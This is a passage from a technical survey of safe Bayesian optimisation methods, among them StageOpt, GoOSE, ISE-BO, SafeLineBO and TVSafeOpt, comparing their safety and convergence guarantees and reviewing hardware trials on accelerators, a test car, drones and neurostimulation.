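The wider region also widens the bounds. For squared exponential and Matérn kernels in d dimensions, the posterior standard deviation at lengthscale ℓ is at most (ℓ/ℓ′)^(d/2) times the one at a shorter lengthscale ℓ′. For two gains (d = 2) and lengthscales from 0.05 to 0.2, using this inequality to cover the whole region multiplies the standard deviation at 0.05 by 4, which is equivalent to raising β from 3 to 12. The bounds must also allow for changes in the posterior mean with the lengthscale.

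Early in a search there are few readings, so the prior largely determines the shortest lengthscale in the region. If the engineer gives short lengthscales too little weight, the bounds can still be too narrow. The guarantee averages over lengthscales drawn from the prior as well as over functions.

*Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, 2024) extended these bounds to searches that combine trials on the real system with trials on a model of it. The unknown parameters then include how similar the model is to the real system.

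### Requirements and guarantees compared

All the methods below also need at least one safe seed.

| Method | What must be known | What is promised | What is lost compared with SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoSBO | Lipschitz constant L and noise limit E | no unsafe trial in any run | the convergence proof and the benefit of averaging readings |
| Norm estimated from random functions (2025 version) | kernel, noise constant R, and a distribution of functions with norms like that of f | no unsafe trial in a run, with probability (1 − γ)(1 − δ) and confidence 1 − κ | the guarantee for each fixed function |
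| Bounds from sampled functions | a distribution that f could have come from, and the noise distribution | each trial safe with probability 1 − ν and confidence 1 − κ | the guarantees for each fixed function and for the whole run |
| Feedback on violations | which trials were unsafe, or a limit on the noise tail | at most a fraction α of trials unsafe | the promise of no violation |
| Feedback with an estimated baseline | comparable earlier data on the baseline | an average rate of violations of at most α | the promise of no violation, and any limit for a single run |
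| Region of lengthscales | a prior on the kernel's parameters, and the noise distribution | valid bounds with high probability, averaged over the prior | the guarantee for each fixed function, and narrow bounds |

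## More parameters and fewer wasted trials

SafeOpt becomes impractical with more than about three parameters, because it has to examine every setting on a grid, which takes too much computing time. Even with one or two parameters, it can waste trials enlarging the safe set in directions where the best setting cannot lie. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the other.

### What a grid costs

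SafeOpt builds its safe set, its potential maximisers and its expanders by checking the settings on a grid one at a time. With 50 values per parameter, two parameters give 2,500 settings, four give 6.25 million and six give about 16 billion. Finding expanders is the slowest step, because the program may have to compare every certified setting with every uncertified one. If half the grid is certified, there are up to 1.6 million pairs to compare with two parameters and about 10 trillion with four.

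*Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) timed SafeOpt on a simulated ball-screw drive with three controller gains. A run of three to five iterations took 4 seconds with a grid of 10 settings, 14 seconds with 1,000 and 56 seconds with 2,500. Even the 2,500-setting grid allows fewer than 14 values per gain. Coarser grids also produced worse controllers, with final scores of −10.2, −7.0 and −4.3 from coarsest to finest.

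Their remedy is pattern search, which tests a few points around the current best one, doubles the spacing after an improvement and halves it otherwise. On the same task it reached a score of −3.4 in 17 seconds. Zagorowska and colleagues leave its effect on the guarantees to future work, but it should be easy to keep the method safe by calculating the lower bounds at the setting that pattern search returns and rejecting that setting if any bound is below its limit. An inaccurate search may then waste a trial, but it cannot cause an unsafe one as long as the bounds are valid.

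### Trials at the edge of the safe set

A faster program would still run the same trials. In the earlier grid of eleven settings from 0 to 1, with a floor of 0 and L = 2, the setting 0.3 had an upper bound of 0.35 and was an expander because it might still certify 0.2. Suppose 0.8 has a lower bound of 1. The score rises by at most 2 per unit of distance, so no setting from 0 to 0.2 can score above 0.35 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.95. Expanding to the left therefore can't find a setting better than 0.8, but SafeOpt still tries 0.3 whenever 0.3 has the widest interval.

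The waste probably grows with the number of parameters, because the safe set has more settings on its edge. A certified block with 50 settings along each side has 2 edge settings in one dimension, 196 in two and about 940,000 in four.

### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) splits the search into two stages. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first tries only expanders, always picking the one with the widest constraint interval. It switches to GP-UCB within the safe set when no expander has an interval wider than ε, or after a planned number of trials. Unlike SafeOpt, it never compares the width of an objective interval with that of a constraint interval, a comparison whose result depends on the units used. The first stage doesn't need the objective, so a doctor could begin by asking a patient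 only whether each stimulus is comfortable.

StageOpt certifies settings exactly as SafeOpt does, so SafeOpt's safety proof also applies to StageOpt. The theorem uses the same δ for every constraint, but StageOpt models the constraints separately, so the engineer has to split δ between them.

The proved limit on the expansion stage has the same form as SafeOpt's t*. The second stage comes within ζ of the best score in the safe set after Y trials, where

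4β √(2γ/Y) ≤ ζ

With β = 6, γ = 10 and ζ = 0.1, Y is about 1.2 million trials, in addition to the 3.2 million that expansion needed in the earlier example. The proofs therefore give no reason to expect StageOpt to be faster than SafeOpt, and the evidence in its favour comes from experiments.

In simulations on a 25 × 25 grid, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. With a single constraint, the two performed similarly. The constraint functions had a tenth of the objective's amplitude, which favoured StageOpt if SafeOpt compared unscaled confidence-interval widths.

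Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose electrode patterns for spinal cord stimulation in a tetraplegic patient, with 564 trials over ten weeks. No trial used an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that the search had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations, and the patterns clearly surpassed their best choice only after about 400. Expanding the safe region first therefore took up most of the therapy. The method assumes that the patient's response stays the same over the ten weeks, so recovery could explain part of the late improvement.

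### Expanding only towards a suggested setting

StageOpt still explores every part of the reachable set. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, let an ordinary optimiser decide where expansion is worthwhile. Their algorithm, GoOSE, works as follows:

1. It calculates an *optimistic set* of all settings that it might eventually certify if the constraint were as high as its upper bounds allow, less the accuracy ε.
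2. An optimiser with no safety rule, such as GP-UCB, suggests a setting from this set.
3. If the suggestion is certified, GoOSE tries it and returns the score to the optimiser.
4. If not, GoOSE looks for the uncertified settings closest to the suggestion that a single trial might certify. It then tries the most uncertain certified setting that could do so.
5. It repeats step 4 until it has certified the suggestion or removed it from the optimistic set. In the second case, the optimiser suggests another setting.

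In the example above, GP-UCB stops suggesting settings from 0 to 0.2 once their upper bounds fall below 1, and GoOSE then does not expand in that direction. If a suggested setting lies beyond an unsafe region, GoOSE eventually discards it, but GoSafeOpt, which has a backup controller, may still reach it.

The safety proof holds for any rule that decides which settings are "closest". If the engineer measures distance by the kernel, GoOSE needs no separate Lipschitz constant, because the norm bound B serves as L. Turchetta and colleagues prove that the number of trials used for expansion is at most about SafeOpt's t*. Apart from those trials, the optimiser performs as if the safe set had been fixed and known from the start, so it keeps its own convergence guarantee. In the worst case, the optimiser suggests settings everywhere and GoOSE saves no trials.

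In tests on random functions, GoOSE's average shortfall fell faster than those of SafeOpt and StageOpt, and the difference was larger with two parameters than with one. These tests used β = 3 and certified settings as safe using only the GP bound, so neither theorem applies to them. GoOSE also planned routes for a simulated rover on maps of Mars, where it had to avoid steep slopes. It found a first safe path using 30 per cent as many measurements as a method that explored in all directions.

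### Measuring what a trial reveals about safety

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all prioritise trials where the function value is most uncertain. This uncertainty does not always matter for safety, since a constraint value can be uncertain but almost surely positive. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) therefore directly measure how much a trial would reveal about whether other settings are safe. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

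For any setting z, the GP gives a probability p that z violates the constraint. The *entropy*, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), measures the uncertainty about whether it does. Entropy is highest, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when p is one half, and close to 0 when the answer is nearly certain. The value of a trial at x is the largest expected fall in entropy it would cause at any z.

The exact expectation has no closed formula, so Bottero and colleagues use a close approximation to the entropy. Let m be the posterior mean at z divided by its standard deviation, and let r be the fraction of the variance at z that a trial at x would remove. Their formula for the expected fall is then equivalent to

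ln 2 · [exp(−0.46m²) − √((1 − r)/(1 − 0.08r)) · exp(−0.46m²/(1 − 0.08r))]

If z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe (m = 0) and the trial removes 64 per cent of its variance, the expected fall is 0.27. If the trial removes only 4 per cent, the expected fall is 0.013. If z is three standard deviations above the limit, even the more informative trial gives an expected fall of only 0.006, because its result would hardly change the probability that z is safe.

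The algorithm, called ISE-BO, also calculates how much each trial would reveal about the best safe score. It then chooses the certified setting where the larger of the two information gains is highest. Noise enters through r, so a trial in a low-noise region gives more information than an otherwise identical trial in a noisy one. SafeOpt does not account for this difference when it selects trials.

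ISE-BO certifies settings as safe by the GP-only rule, and they stay certified. It needs neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant, and its safety proof covers continuous ranges. However, it has to optimise over x and z together, which doubles the number of variables. For problems with more parameters, Bottero and colleagues restrict each step to a random line.

The convergence theorems apply only to finite sets of settings. They also define the reachable set differently from SafeOpt, as the settings that *every* GP with valid bounds would certify once the current safe set was known to accuracy ε. In the earlier example where the GP-only rule could not leave the seed 0.5, this set contains only 0.5, so the theorem holds even though the search never moves. The proven bound on the number of trials also includes a factor of about exp(0.46M²β/ε), where M limits the size of the posterior mean. With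 M = 1, β = 6 and ε = 0.1, this factor alone is almost a trillion.

In tests on 50 pairs of random functions with two parameters, ISE-BO performed about as well as SafeOpt, and the two also performed similarly on a simulated Furuta pendulum. ISE-BO did better in two kinds of test:

- In one problem, the route to the best setting led through a long stretch barely above the limit. SafeOpt explored this stretch only with a well-chosen Lipschitz constant.
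- In problems with four and six parameters, half of the range was noisier than the other half. ISE-BO expanded further through the quiet half.

On the random functions, ISE-BO and SafeOpt both had a reported safety violation rate of 0.001, compared with 0.379 for a search without constraints. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they look more like fractions. If so, a run of 100 trials with ISE-BO or SafeOpt had about 0.1 unsafe trials on average.

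### Searching along lines

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) presents SafeLineBO, an algorithm that runs SafeOpt on one line at a time. It draws a line through the best setting so far, uses SafeOpt to find a better setting on that line, and repeats from there in a new direction. The direction can be random, parallel to one parameter's axis, or an estimate of the steepest improvement. Each line can be divided into the same number of points, such as 50, whether the problem has 2 parameters or 40.

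Every trial is still a SafeOpt trial, so the safety proof still applies. If one GP models the function across all parameters, its bounds cover every line at once. If each line has its own GP, the engineer has to divide δ among the lines.

The convergence results are for LineBO, the version without constraints. After K random lines, the remaining shortfall is at most of the order

(ln(1/δ)/K)^(2/(d_e − 1)) + ε

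where d_e is the number of independent directions in which the function actually varies. Halving the first term takes 4 times as many lines for d_e = 5 and about 1,000 times as many for d_e = 21. Close to an optimum where the function curves in every direction, progress is much faster, and the number of trials grows only polynomially with the number of parameters.

Safety constraints can prevent the search from reaching the optimum. Suppose the safe set is U-shaped, with the search starting at the tip of one arm and the best setting at the tip of the other. The straight line between the tips leaves the safe set. The route round the bend may lead through lower scores, and a search that always continues from its best setting would not follow it. SafeOpt on a full grid can solve such problems. If the safe set is convex, the straight line to the optimum is always safe.

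Kirschner and colleagues used line searches to tune up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which produces X-ray pulses. One trial takes less than a second. After about 600 trials, or 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than with the experts' previous setting. The safe version of the method kept the pulse energy above a floor. Electron losses are another safety limit, but the monitors for them were not available during the tests.

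For searches without safety constraints, *BOIDS* (2024) reports that LineBO no longer competes with the best high-dimensional methods. It suggests that this is because LineBO uses random directions and each line offers a limited choice of settings.

### Swarms and additive kernels on a motor

In 2017, Duivenvoorden and colleagues replaced SafeOpt's grid with a *particle swarm*, a population of candidate settings that move around and share information about good regions. According to Zagorowska and colleagues, this variant keeps SafeOpt's confidence intervals but picks the next trial differently, and the swarm needs extra adjustments to work well. Bottero and colleagues note that it has no exploration guarantee. As with pattern search, a final check of the lower bounds would preserve the safety proof.

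*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes the kernel instead. A squared exponential kernel for six parameters is a product of six one-dimensional kernels. If two settings differ by one lengthscale in every parameter, each one-dimensional kernel is 0.61 and the product is 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05, so we learn almost nothing about one setting from a trial at the other. An *additive kernel* sums the six one-dimensional kernels and every product of two or more of them, which makes 63 terms. If we divide the sum by 63 so that k(x, x) = 1, the same pair of settings has a kernel value of 0.26.

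Each trial then gives information about a wider region, but the norm bound has to be chosen for the new kernel. A function that depends on all six parameters jointly can have a norm up to √63 ≈ 8 times as large under this kernel as under the product kernel, so an engineer who keeps the old bound B may certify unsafe settings.

SafeCtrlBO has two stages, like StageOpt. In the first stage, it tries the most uncertain setting on the boundary of the safe set, where a lower bound equals its limit, instead of searching for expanders. This change reduced the computing time per trial from about 48 seconds to 28, but it also means that every first-stage trial is on the boundary, where the risk is greatest if the bounds are too narrow.

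The safety argument holds if the bounds are valid, but the convergence theorems are weak. Wang and colleagues define the reachable region as the algorithm's safe set once its boundary intervals become narrow, so the theorem cannot show that the search finds every point it could safely reach. For the second stage, they use the information gain of a linear model, but the linear rate does not appear to apply. The 63 terms include the ordinary product kernel, so the true information gain must be at least as large as that kernel's.

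In simulations with 2, 6 and 10 parameters and at most 200 trials, none of the safe methods broke a constraint. SafeCtrlBO was competitive with the swarm methods, while line searches did worse. Kirschner and colleagues had found that line searches did better than swarm methods, but with far more trials.

Wang and colleagues then tuned six gains of a real electric motor, with five runs of 100 trials for each method. SafeCtrlBO raised the performance score from 11.7 to 28.8 in its best run, compared with 23.7 for the better of the two swarm methods. But SafeCtrlBO broke a limit in 39 of its 500 trials. The swarm version of SafeOpt also did so in 39 trials, and the swarm version of StageOpt in 61. Most violations were of the performance floor, and the rest were of a limit on steady-state error. Wang and colleagues regard both as soft limits whose violation does not endanger the motor. Still,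 a violation rate of 8 per cent is far above what a valid bound would give, and it would be unacceptable for a hard limit.

### A union of certified balls

LoS-GP-UCB extends LoSBO, which certifies settings using only a Lipschitz constant L and a noise limit E, to more parameters. Each reading certifies at most one ball of settings around the setting tried, so the safe set is the union of these balls plus the seeds. LoS-GP-UCB uses an ordinary gradient method to find the highest upper confidence bound in each ball, then tries the setting with the highest bound overall. It needs no grid because the balls are simple shapes and the program can search them in parallel.

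LoSBO's safety proof still applies to LoS-GP-UCB, but there is no convergence proof. Running GP-UCB within a safe set may fail to expand the set, as the tests of Safe-UCB showed. In one-dimensional tests by LoSBO's developers, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt given a correct norm bound. With 2, 6 and 10 parameters, they compared LoS-GP-UCB only with random search.

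A ball of fixed radius also covers a smaller share of the search space as the number of parameters grows, and no program can avoid this. If each parameter ranges from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.45 around the centre covers 64 per cent of the space with two parameters, 4 per cent with six and less than 0.1 per cent with ten.

### Choosing a method

The table assumes that β, B and any Lipschitz constant are correct. Every method except LoS-GP-UCB loses the safety guarantee for a fixed function if β is set to a constant such as 2 or 3 instead of a proven factor.

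| Method | Safety proof | Convergence proof |
|---|---|---|
| StageOpt | yes | yes, on a grid |
| GoOSE | yes | yes, on a grid |
| ISE-BO | yes, including continuous ranges | on a grid, for a reachable set that may be tiny |
| SafeLineBO | yes | only if the safe set has a suitable shape |
| LineBO without constraints | no | yes |
| Pattern search or particle swarm | yes, with a final check of the lower bounds | no |
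| SafeCtrlBO | yes, if B suits the additive kernel | not for a fixed reachable set |
| LoS-GP-UCB | yes, from L and E | no |

The number of parameters and the budget of trials narrow the choice:

- With up to three parameters and tens of trials, a grid is affordable and GoOSE seems the best fit, because it doesn't spend the budget on mapping the whole safe set. ISE-BO is an alternative if the noise differs between settings.
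- With up to three parameters and hundreds of trials, StageOpt is reasonable, especially if the operator also wants a list of safe settings.
- With about 4 to 20 parameters and up to 200 trials, LoS-GP-UCB suits precise measurements and a known L. SafeCtrlBO is an option if occasional violations are tolerable.
- With 10 to 100 parameters and hundreds or thousands of quick trials, SafeLineBO has the best evidence.
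- With many parameters and only tens of trials, none of these methods has been shown to work. It is safer to tune a few parameters at a time, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did when they optimised the quadrotor's controllers for each axis separately.

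## Trials on real systems and under changing conditions

In a simulation, the programmer knows the true function and can count every unsafe trial. Tests on recorded data are more realistic, but they can only use settings that somebody has already tried. A live search tests untried settings on a machine or a patient, but usually too few times to measure a failure rate.

### Replayed ratings and muscle responses

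Sui and colleagues tested the original SafeOpt on random functions and on two sets of recorded data. The random functions matched the algorithm's assumptions exactly, and SafeOpt was very unlikely to try a setting below the floor.

The film test used the MovieLens data, in which 943 people rated some of 1,682 films from 1 to 5. Sui and colleagues used one group's ratings to describe each film by 20 numbers and to estimate how strongly people tend to respond to each number. They modelled a new user's rating as a weighted sum of the film's 20 numbers plus noise, which is a GP with a linear kernel. Each algorithm made 300 recommendations, all from films the user had rated. For the user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four choices were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, and all four scored above the floor.

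In the test on rats with spinal cord injuries, each setting had four coordinates that gave the positions of the two electrodes. The score was the lower limb muscle activity that the stimulation triggered. The data came from 351 stimulations with 126 different configurations.

Sui and colleagues ran each replay in two ways, stopping an algorithm at its first violation or letting it continue. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set in both tests. It made unsafe film recommendations "only very rarely", and the results for the rats were similar. Sui and colleagues give no failure rate to compare with δ. Some of the unsafe recommendations may have been due to noise, since 20 numbers do not fully determine whether somebody likes a film.

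The replay on rats was easier than a live search because Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations, which would not have been available at the start of a live search. The recorded responses also could not change with the order in which the algorithm chose the stimulations, whereas a real animal may tire or recover.

### How many hardware studies use safe methods

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimisation tuned a controller directly on hardware. Of these, 57 used the method without extensions and 16 used safe exploration. Another ten dealt with unknown constraints but allowed the search to violate them.

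The review classifies six of the 16 safe studies as using laboratory demonstrators, such as quadrotors and pendulums, and five as using industrial or process systems. None of the 17 medical studies is among the 16 safe ones. The true number of safe studies is probably somewhat higher, because the review does not claim to cover every journal.

In the safe optimisation studies, researchers usually chose the kernel and β by judgement, setting β to 2 or 3, so the results show how cautious heuristics perform rather than how often a proven bound fails.

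### Electrical stimulation of the brain and spine

In the StageOpt study of spinal stimulation, the algorithm certified every setting as safe before trying it in a live search on a patient. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes a live search without this step, which tuned a single parameter, the stimulation amplitude, in six rats. After each response, the program added the rat's reaction time to a GP and chose the next amplitude by balancing exploration and exploitation. In all six rats it settled on a non-zero amplitude, comparable to the one a systematic sweep had found.

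When a search adjusts only the stimulation amplitude, an upper limit may be enough to keep it safe. Fixed limits work less well when the search also chooses where the current flows. According to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, slightly too much current in the wrong place can cause seizures or unwanted effects on movement and thinking, and sensitivity differs between patients. The safe region can therefore have a complicated shape that the doctor does not know in advance.

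The same work found in simulations that standard Bayesian optimisation performs poorly when the treatment's effect is small compared with the noise, as it is in most neurological and psychiatric applications. The model was too uncertain at the edges of the parameter range, so the search ran too many trials there. Small effects would also slow a safe search. If a setting lies 0.3 noise standard deviations above the floor, its lower bound with β = 2 rises above the floor only after about 45 readings.

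### Accelerators with hundreds of limits

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, extended the earlier work on the Swiss Free Electron Laser to a second machine, the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator. They tuned up to 16 parameters under up to 224 constraints and reported promising results on both machines. Most of the constraints concern beam losses measured by monitors along the machine. On the proton accelerator, exceeding the limit at a single monitor shuts down the beam and may damage equipment.

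The search alternates between trying settings in a small ball around the best one so far and searching along a line in the direction of the improvement. Each trial must lie within 0.1 of the current best setting, with every parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1. The limit is there because the feedback systems that keep the beam stable may not be able to follow abrupt changes. If all 16 parameters change by the same amount, each can move by only 2.5 per cent of its range.

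Kirschner and colleagues also require the upper bound on each loss to stay below its limit by a margin τ. The margin allows for fluctuations in the loss, because the GP predicts only its average. Stenger and colleagues likewise define safe optimisation by the noisy values, which is stricter than SafeOpt's requirement on the noise-free function.

Having many constraints requires a larger margin and wider confidence bounds. Suppose all 224 average losses were exactly τ below their limits, with normal noise. To keep the chance that noise alone triggers any monitor in a trial below 1 per cent, τ would have to be about 3.9 noise standard deviations. The bounds also need a smaller δ for each constraint, but dividing 0.05 by 224 raises the term 2 ln(1/δ) in the determinant form of β only from 6.0 to 16.8.

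The operators chose the lengthscale by judgement. During the search they watched live plots of the predicted safe range along each line and could shorten the lengthscale if the range looked too optimistic. In an illustration on an artificial function, lengthscales of 0.1 and 0.2 worked, but 0.5 led to an unsafe trial. Visual checks let experts use knowledge that is hard to put into a formula. However, changing the lengthscale during a run invalidates the proof of the confidence bounds, as does any other refit of the kernel.

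### A test car with two Lipschitz constraints

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra that followed a planned path around a closed track. They used MCLoSBO, which applies LoSBO's certification test to each constraint, with a separate Lipschitz constant L and noise limit E for each.

One trial was a lap, with a speed of about 55 km/h on the straights. The score combined the average errors in position and direction with the largest position error. The constraints were:

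- The car had to stay within 2 metres of its path.
- After a simulated sideways displacement of 1 metre on a straight, the car's rate of turn had to stay below 0.2 radians per second.

The displacement imitates a gust of wind or a sudden steering movement. It was necessary because some controllers followed the bends closely but oscillated on the straight, so measuring position error alone would not have detected the danger.

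The team tuned one parameter in 15 laps and then all three in 13 laps, starting the second search from a safe setting found in the first. Neither search violated a constraint. The best controller scored 70 per cent better than the starting one in the first search and 28 per cent better in the second.

The car did not stop between laps, so the program had to choose each setting while it was still testing the previous one. It treated the GP's prediction for the unfinished lap as a reading, which discouraged the search from choosing a similar setting again. The program used only completed laps to certify new settings, so the predicted reading did not weaken the safety proof.

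Menn and colleagues chose the Lipschitz constants, L, from expert knowledge and simulation. With each parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, L for the position error was 4 in the first search and 10 in the second, and L for the rate of turn was 1.5 in both. In the simulations, the noise limit E was 0.1 for both constraints. If the same limits were used for the car, a lap with a largest position error of 0.5 metres would certify settings within (1.5 − 0.1)/4 = 0.35 in the first search. A peak rate of turn of 0.05 would certify settings only within (0.15 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.03, and a peak above 0.1 would certify none. The rate of turn would therefore have limited most steps.

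Faulty data transmission during the tests produced some false readings, which influenced the search. Menn and colleagues conclude that the method was robust to them, but the proof covers a false reading only if its error is below E. A reading that is too high by more than E can lead the method to certify an unsafe setting. The absence of violations is therefore partly due to cautious constants or luck. Two searches without a violation are also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent per search.

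In simulation, MCLoSBO and SafeOpt-MC both completed 100 runs with one, two and three parameters without a violation, and the standard versions found similarly good controllers. Menn and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which refitting the kernel of SafeOpt-MC led to safety violations, a risk that MCLoSBO avoids.

### Conditions that the operator can measure

All these searches assume that the functions stay the same from trial to trial. But a drone's battery runs down, and a controller that is safe on a calm day may be unsafe in wind. If the operator can measure such a condition before a trial, the search can treat it as a *context* z, an input that is measured but not chosen.

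In the contextual version of SafeOpt-MC, Berkenkamp and colleagues multiply the kernel for settings by a kernel for contexts:

k((x, i, z), (x′, i′, z′)) = k_x((x, i), (x′, i′)) · k_z(z, z′)

The index i again distinguishes the objective from the constraints. A trial is informative about another setting and context only if both are similar to those of the trial. At each trial, the algorithm calculates the safe set for the current context and chooses a setting from it as usual.

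The theorem requires at least one certified setting for every context that arises. The engineer can supply a seed for each context, or the algorithm can stop and ask an expert whenever the safe set is empty. If the usual assumptions also hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ

g_i(x_t, z_t) ≥ 0 for every trial t and every constraint i

The algorithm also finds a setting within ε of the best reachable one for a context z once it has seen that context often enough. The required number of trials n(z) satisfies

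n(z)/(β²γ(z)) ≥ C(|R̄₀(S₀(z))| + 1)/ε²

Here γ(z) is the information gain for that context alone, and S₀(z) is its seed set. The factor β covers all contexts jointly, so trials in other contexts increase the proven number, even though in practice they help by providing related data. Running a separate search for each context would avoid this, but each search would have its own failure probability and could not learn from the others.

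Berkenkamp and colleagues used the method to make their quadrotor fly faster. They already had data from flights around a circle at 1 metre per second, and treated speed as the context. Before each flight, they selected the highest speed at which they could use the model to certify some pair of controller parameters as safe. They safely increased the speed to 1.8 metres per second, beyond which the drone would have violated the limit on tracking error. The best controllers at high speed were less aggressive, because the drone could no longer keep up with its target.

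The speed had to rise gradually. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a lengthscale of 0.25 metres per second for the context. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness 3/2, the kernel value between 1 and 1.8 metres per second is only 0.03, so the first flights gave almost no direct information about the final speed. If a constraint value is known exactly and lies one prior standard deviation above its limit, then with β = 2 the same controller is certified for an increase of about 0.08 metres per second. Going from 1 to 1.8 metres per second takes ten such steps.

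This experiment satisfied the theorem's main assumption because the team selected only speeds with a certified setting. Operators can't select the weather, however, so if the wind rises suddenly during a flight, the safe set for the new context may be empty, and the drone needs a safe way to land. Stenger and colleagues point out that the context also has to stay roughly constant during a trial.

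### Certificates that expire

Wear and ageing change a system in ways that don't return it to earlier conditions. Time can serve as the context, but each moment occurs only once, so the convergence theorem for repeated contexts no longer helps. Safety is also harder to maintain, because SafeOpt keeps the highest lower bound it has ever calculated for a setting, and that bound may no longer hold after the system changes.

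Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, therefore let certificates expire. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, needs a limit D on how much any function can change at a fixed setting during one time step. (They allow this limit to vary with time.) At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It widens the previous confidence interval by D at both ends.
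2. It intersects the result with the current GP interval, which comes from a kernel over settings and time.
3. It certifies x′ if, for every constraint, some x in the previous safe set satisfies l_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) − D ≥ 0.

Subtracting D in the last step keeps the certified settings safe for one more time step. Suppose L = 2, D = 0.1 and a setting has a lower bound of 0.5. Without drift, it would certify all settings within a distance of 0.25 indefinitely. With drift and no new information, its lower bound falls to 0.4 after one step, and it certifies settings within 0.15. After four steps it certifies only itself, and after five it is no longer certified. The search therefore has to use some trials to recertify old settings.

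Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting is safe at every time step. The proof still needs a norm bound B, now on a function of both settings and time, and it also needs a valid D. The paper assumes only that the seeds are strictly safe, but the algorithm starts by treating their constraint values as at least D, so an engineer should check that the seeds have this larger margin.

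TVSafeOpt stops if the safe set becomes empty. A compressor in a running plant cannot always stop too, so the operator needs a fallback that does not depend on the search. Long runs are also a problem because old readings gradually lose their value, so new ones keep adding information and γ_t grows roughly in proportion to t instead of levelling off. The proven β_t then grows roughly as √t, which keeps widening the GP bounds.

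The theorem about finding a good setting applies only when the system stops changing for long enough. Li and colleagues report that TVSafeOpt was safer and performed better than SafeOpt on artificial data, and that it stayed safe in a realistic case study with gas compressors.

An alternative is to watch for signs of change and restart the search from a safe backup when they appear. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used this method to tune a quadcopter with changing dynamics. The method does not require a drift limit in advance, but Li and colleagues warn that the trigger may not react reliably. If the first sign of change is an unsafe trial, the restart comes too late to prevent it.

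### Data from simulators and similar systems

A new machine often has a simulator, or a sister machine that somebody has already tuned. Data from either can save many trials, but the safety of the search then depends on how similar the two systems are.

A simulator can provide the mean function of the GP. *Cautious Bayesian Optimization* (Girbés-Juan, Moll and colleagues, 2023) used a prior model this way to tune a simulated line-following robot. The GP then only has to learn the difference between the model and reality, and in a frequentist proof the norm bound B applies to that difference. If the model predicts a constraint value of 0.5 and the difference has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the lower bound with β = 2 is 0.3 before the first trial. The search can certify settings that nobody has tried on the real system, which is efficient if the model is good but dangerous if the model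 misses an instability.

*Multi-task* methods treat the simulator as a second function, related to the real one. Lübsen and colleagues use robust bounds that cover a region of plausible similarities, because the bounds are very sensitive to the similarity. Suppose the simulator gives an exact constraint value of 1, in units of the prior standard deviation, and β = 2. The lower bound for the real system is 0.71 if the correlation between the two functions is 0.99, 0.03 if it is 0.9, and −0.40 if it is 0.8. If the region includes 0.8, the simulator result alone is not enough to certify that the real system meets the constraint. In simulations, Lübsen and colleagues found that a sufficiently accurate model speeds up the search considerably.

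*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, from February 2026, borrows data from other antennas in a mobile network. Its algorithm, CoSBO, tunes the tilt of a new antenna as follows:

1. It compares how the performance of the new antenna and of each existing one depends on another parameter, such as beamwidth.
2. It picks the existing antenna with the highest correlation and copies ten of its tilt results, including the constraint values.
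3. It adds these results to the GP with the correlation as their context. The new antenna's own results have context 1, so the GP trusts them more.
4. It runs SafeOpt-MC with β = 2.

The tests used 15 simulated networks, each with ten starting points. CoSBO found the best tilt about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt-MC. In a real network, where one trial can take a day, this could save a week. The advantage was small for beamwidth. When the researchers chose the least similar antennas, CoSBO performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC.

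These tests measured how quickly the search found good settings, not how many trials were unsafe. The similarity assumption is also a weak basis for safety, because it treats similar performance for beamwidth as evidence of similar constraints for tilt. Correlation also ignores differences in level. If one antenna's coverage is always 0.3 lower than another's, their correlation is 1, and CoSBO would treat the borrowed results as the new antenna's own. With a coverage limit of 0.4, a borrowed value of 0.6 would then certify a setting whose true value is 0.3. The simulations partly hid this problem because the researchers rescaled each network's results to between 0 and 1, using minimum and maximum values that a real operator would not know in advance.

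Borrowed data are safer when used only to guide which certified settings to try first. In LoSBO, for example, an engineer could add them to the GP without affecting the safety proof, because LoSBO certifies new settings using only readings from the real system.

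## What the guarantee says about the states of a physical system

SafeOpt certifies settings. But a drone hits a wall at a particular moment in a flight, because of where it is and how fast it is moving. Engineers call this information the *state*: the quantities that, together with the inputs from then on, determine what the system does next. Let s_k be the state at time step k of a trial, and u_k the input, such as a motor command. A *state constraint* requires

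s_k ∈ A for every time step k

where A is the set of allowed states, such as all states in which the drone is at least 0.3 metres from the wall.

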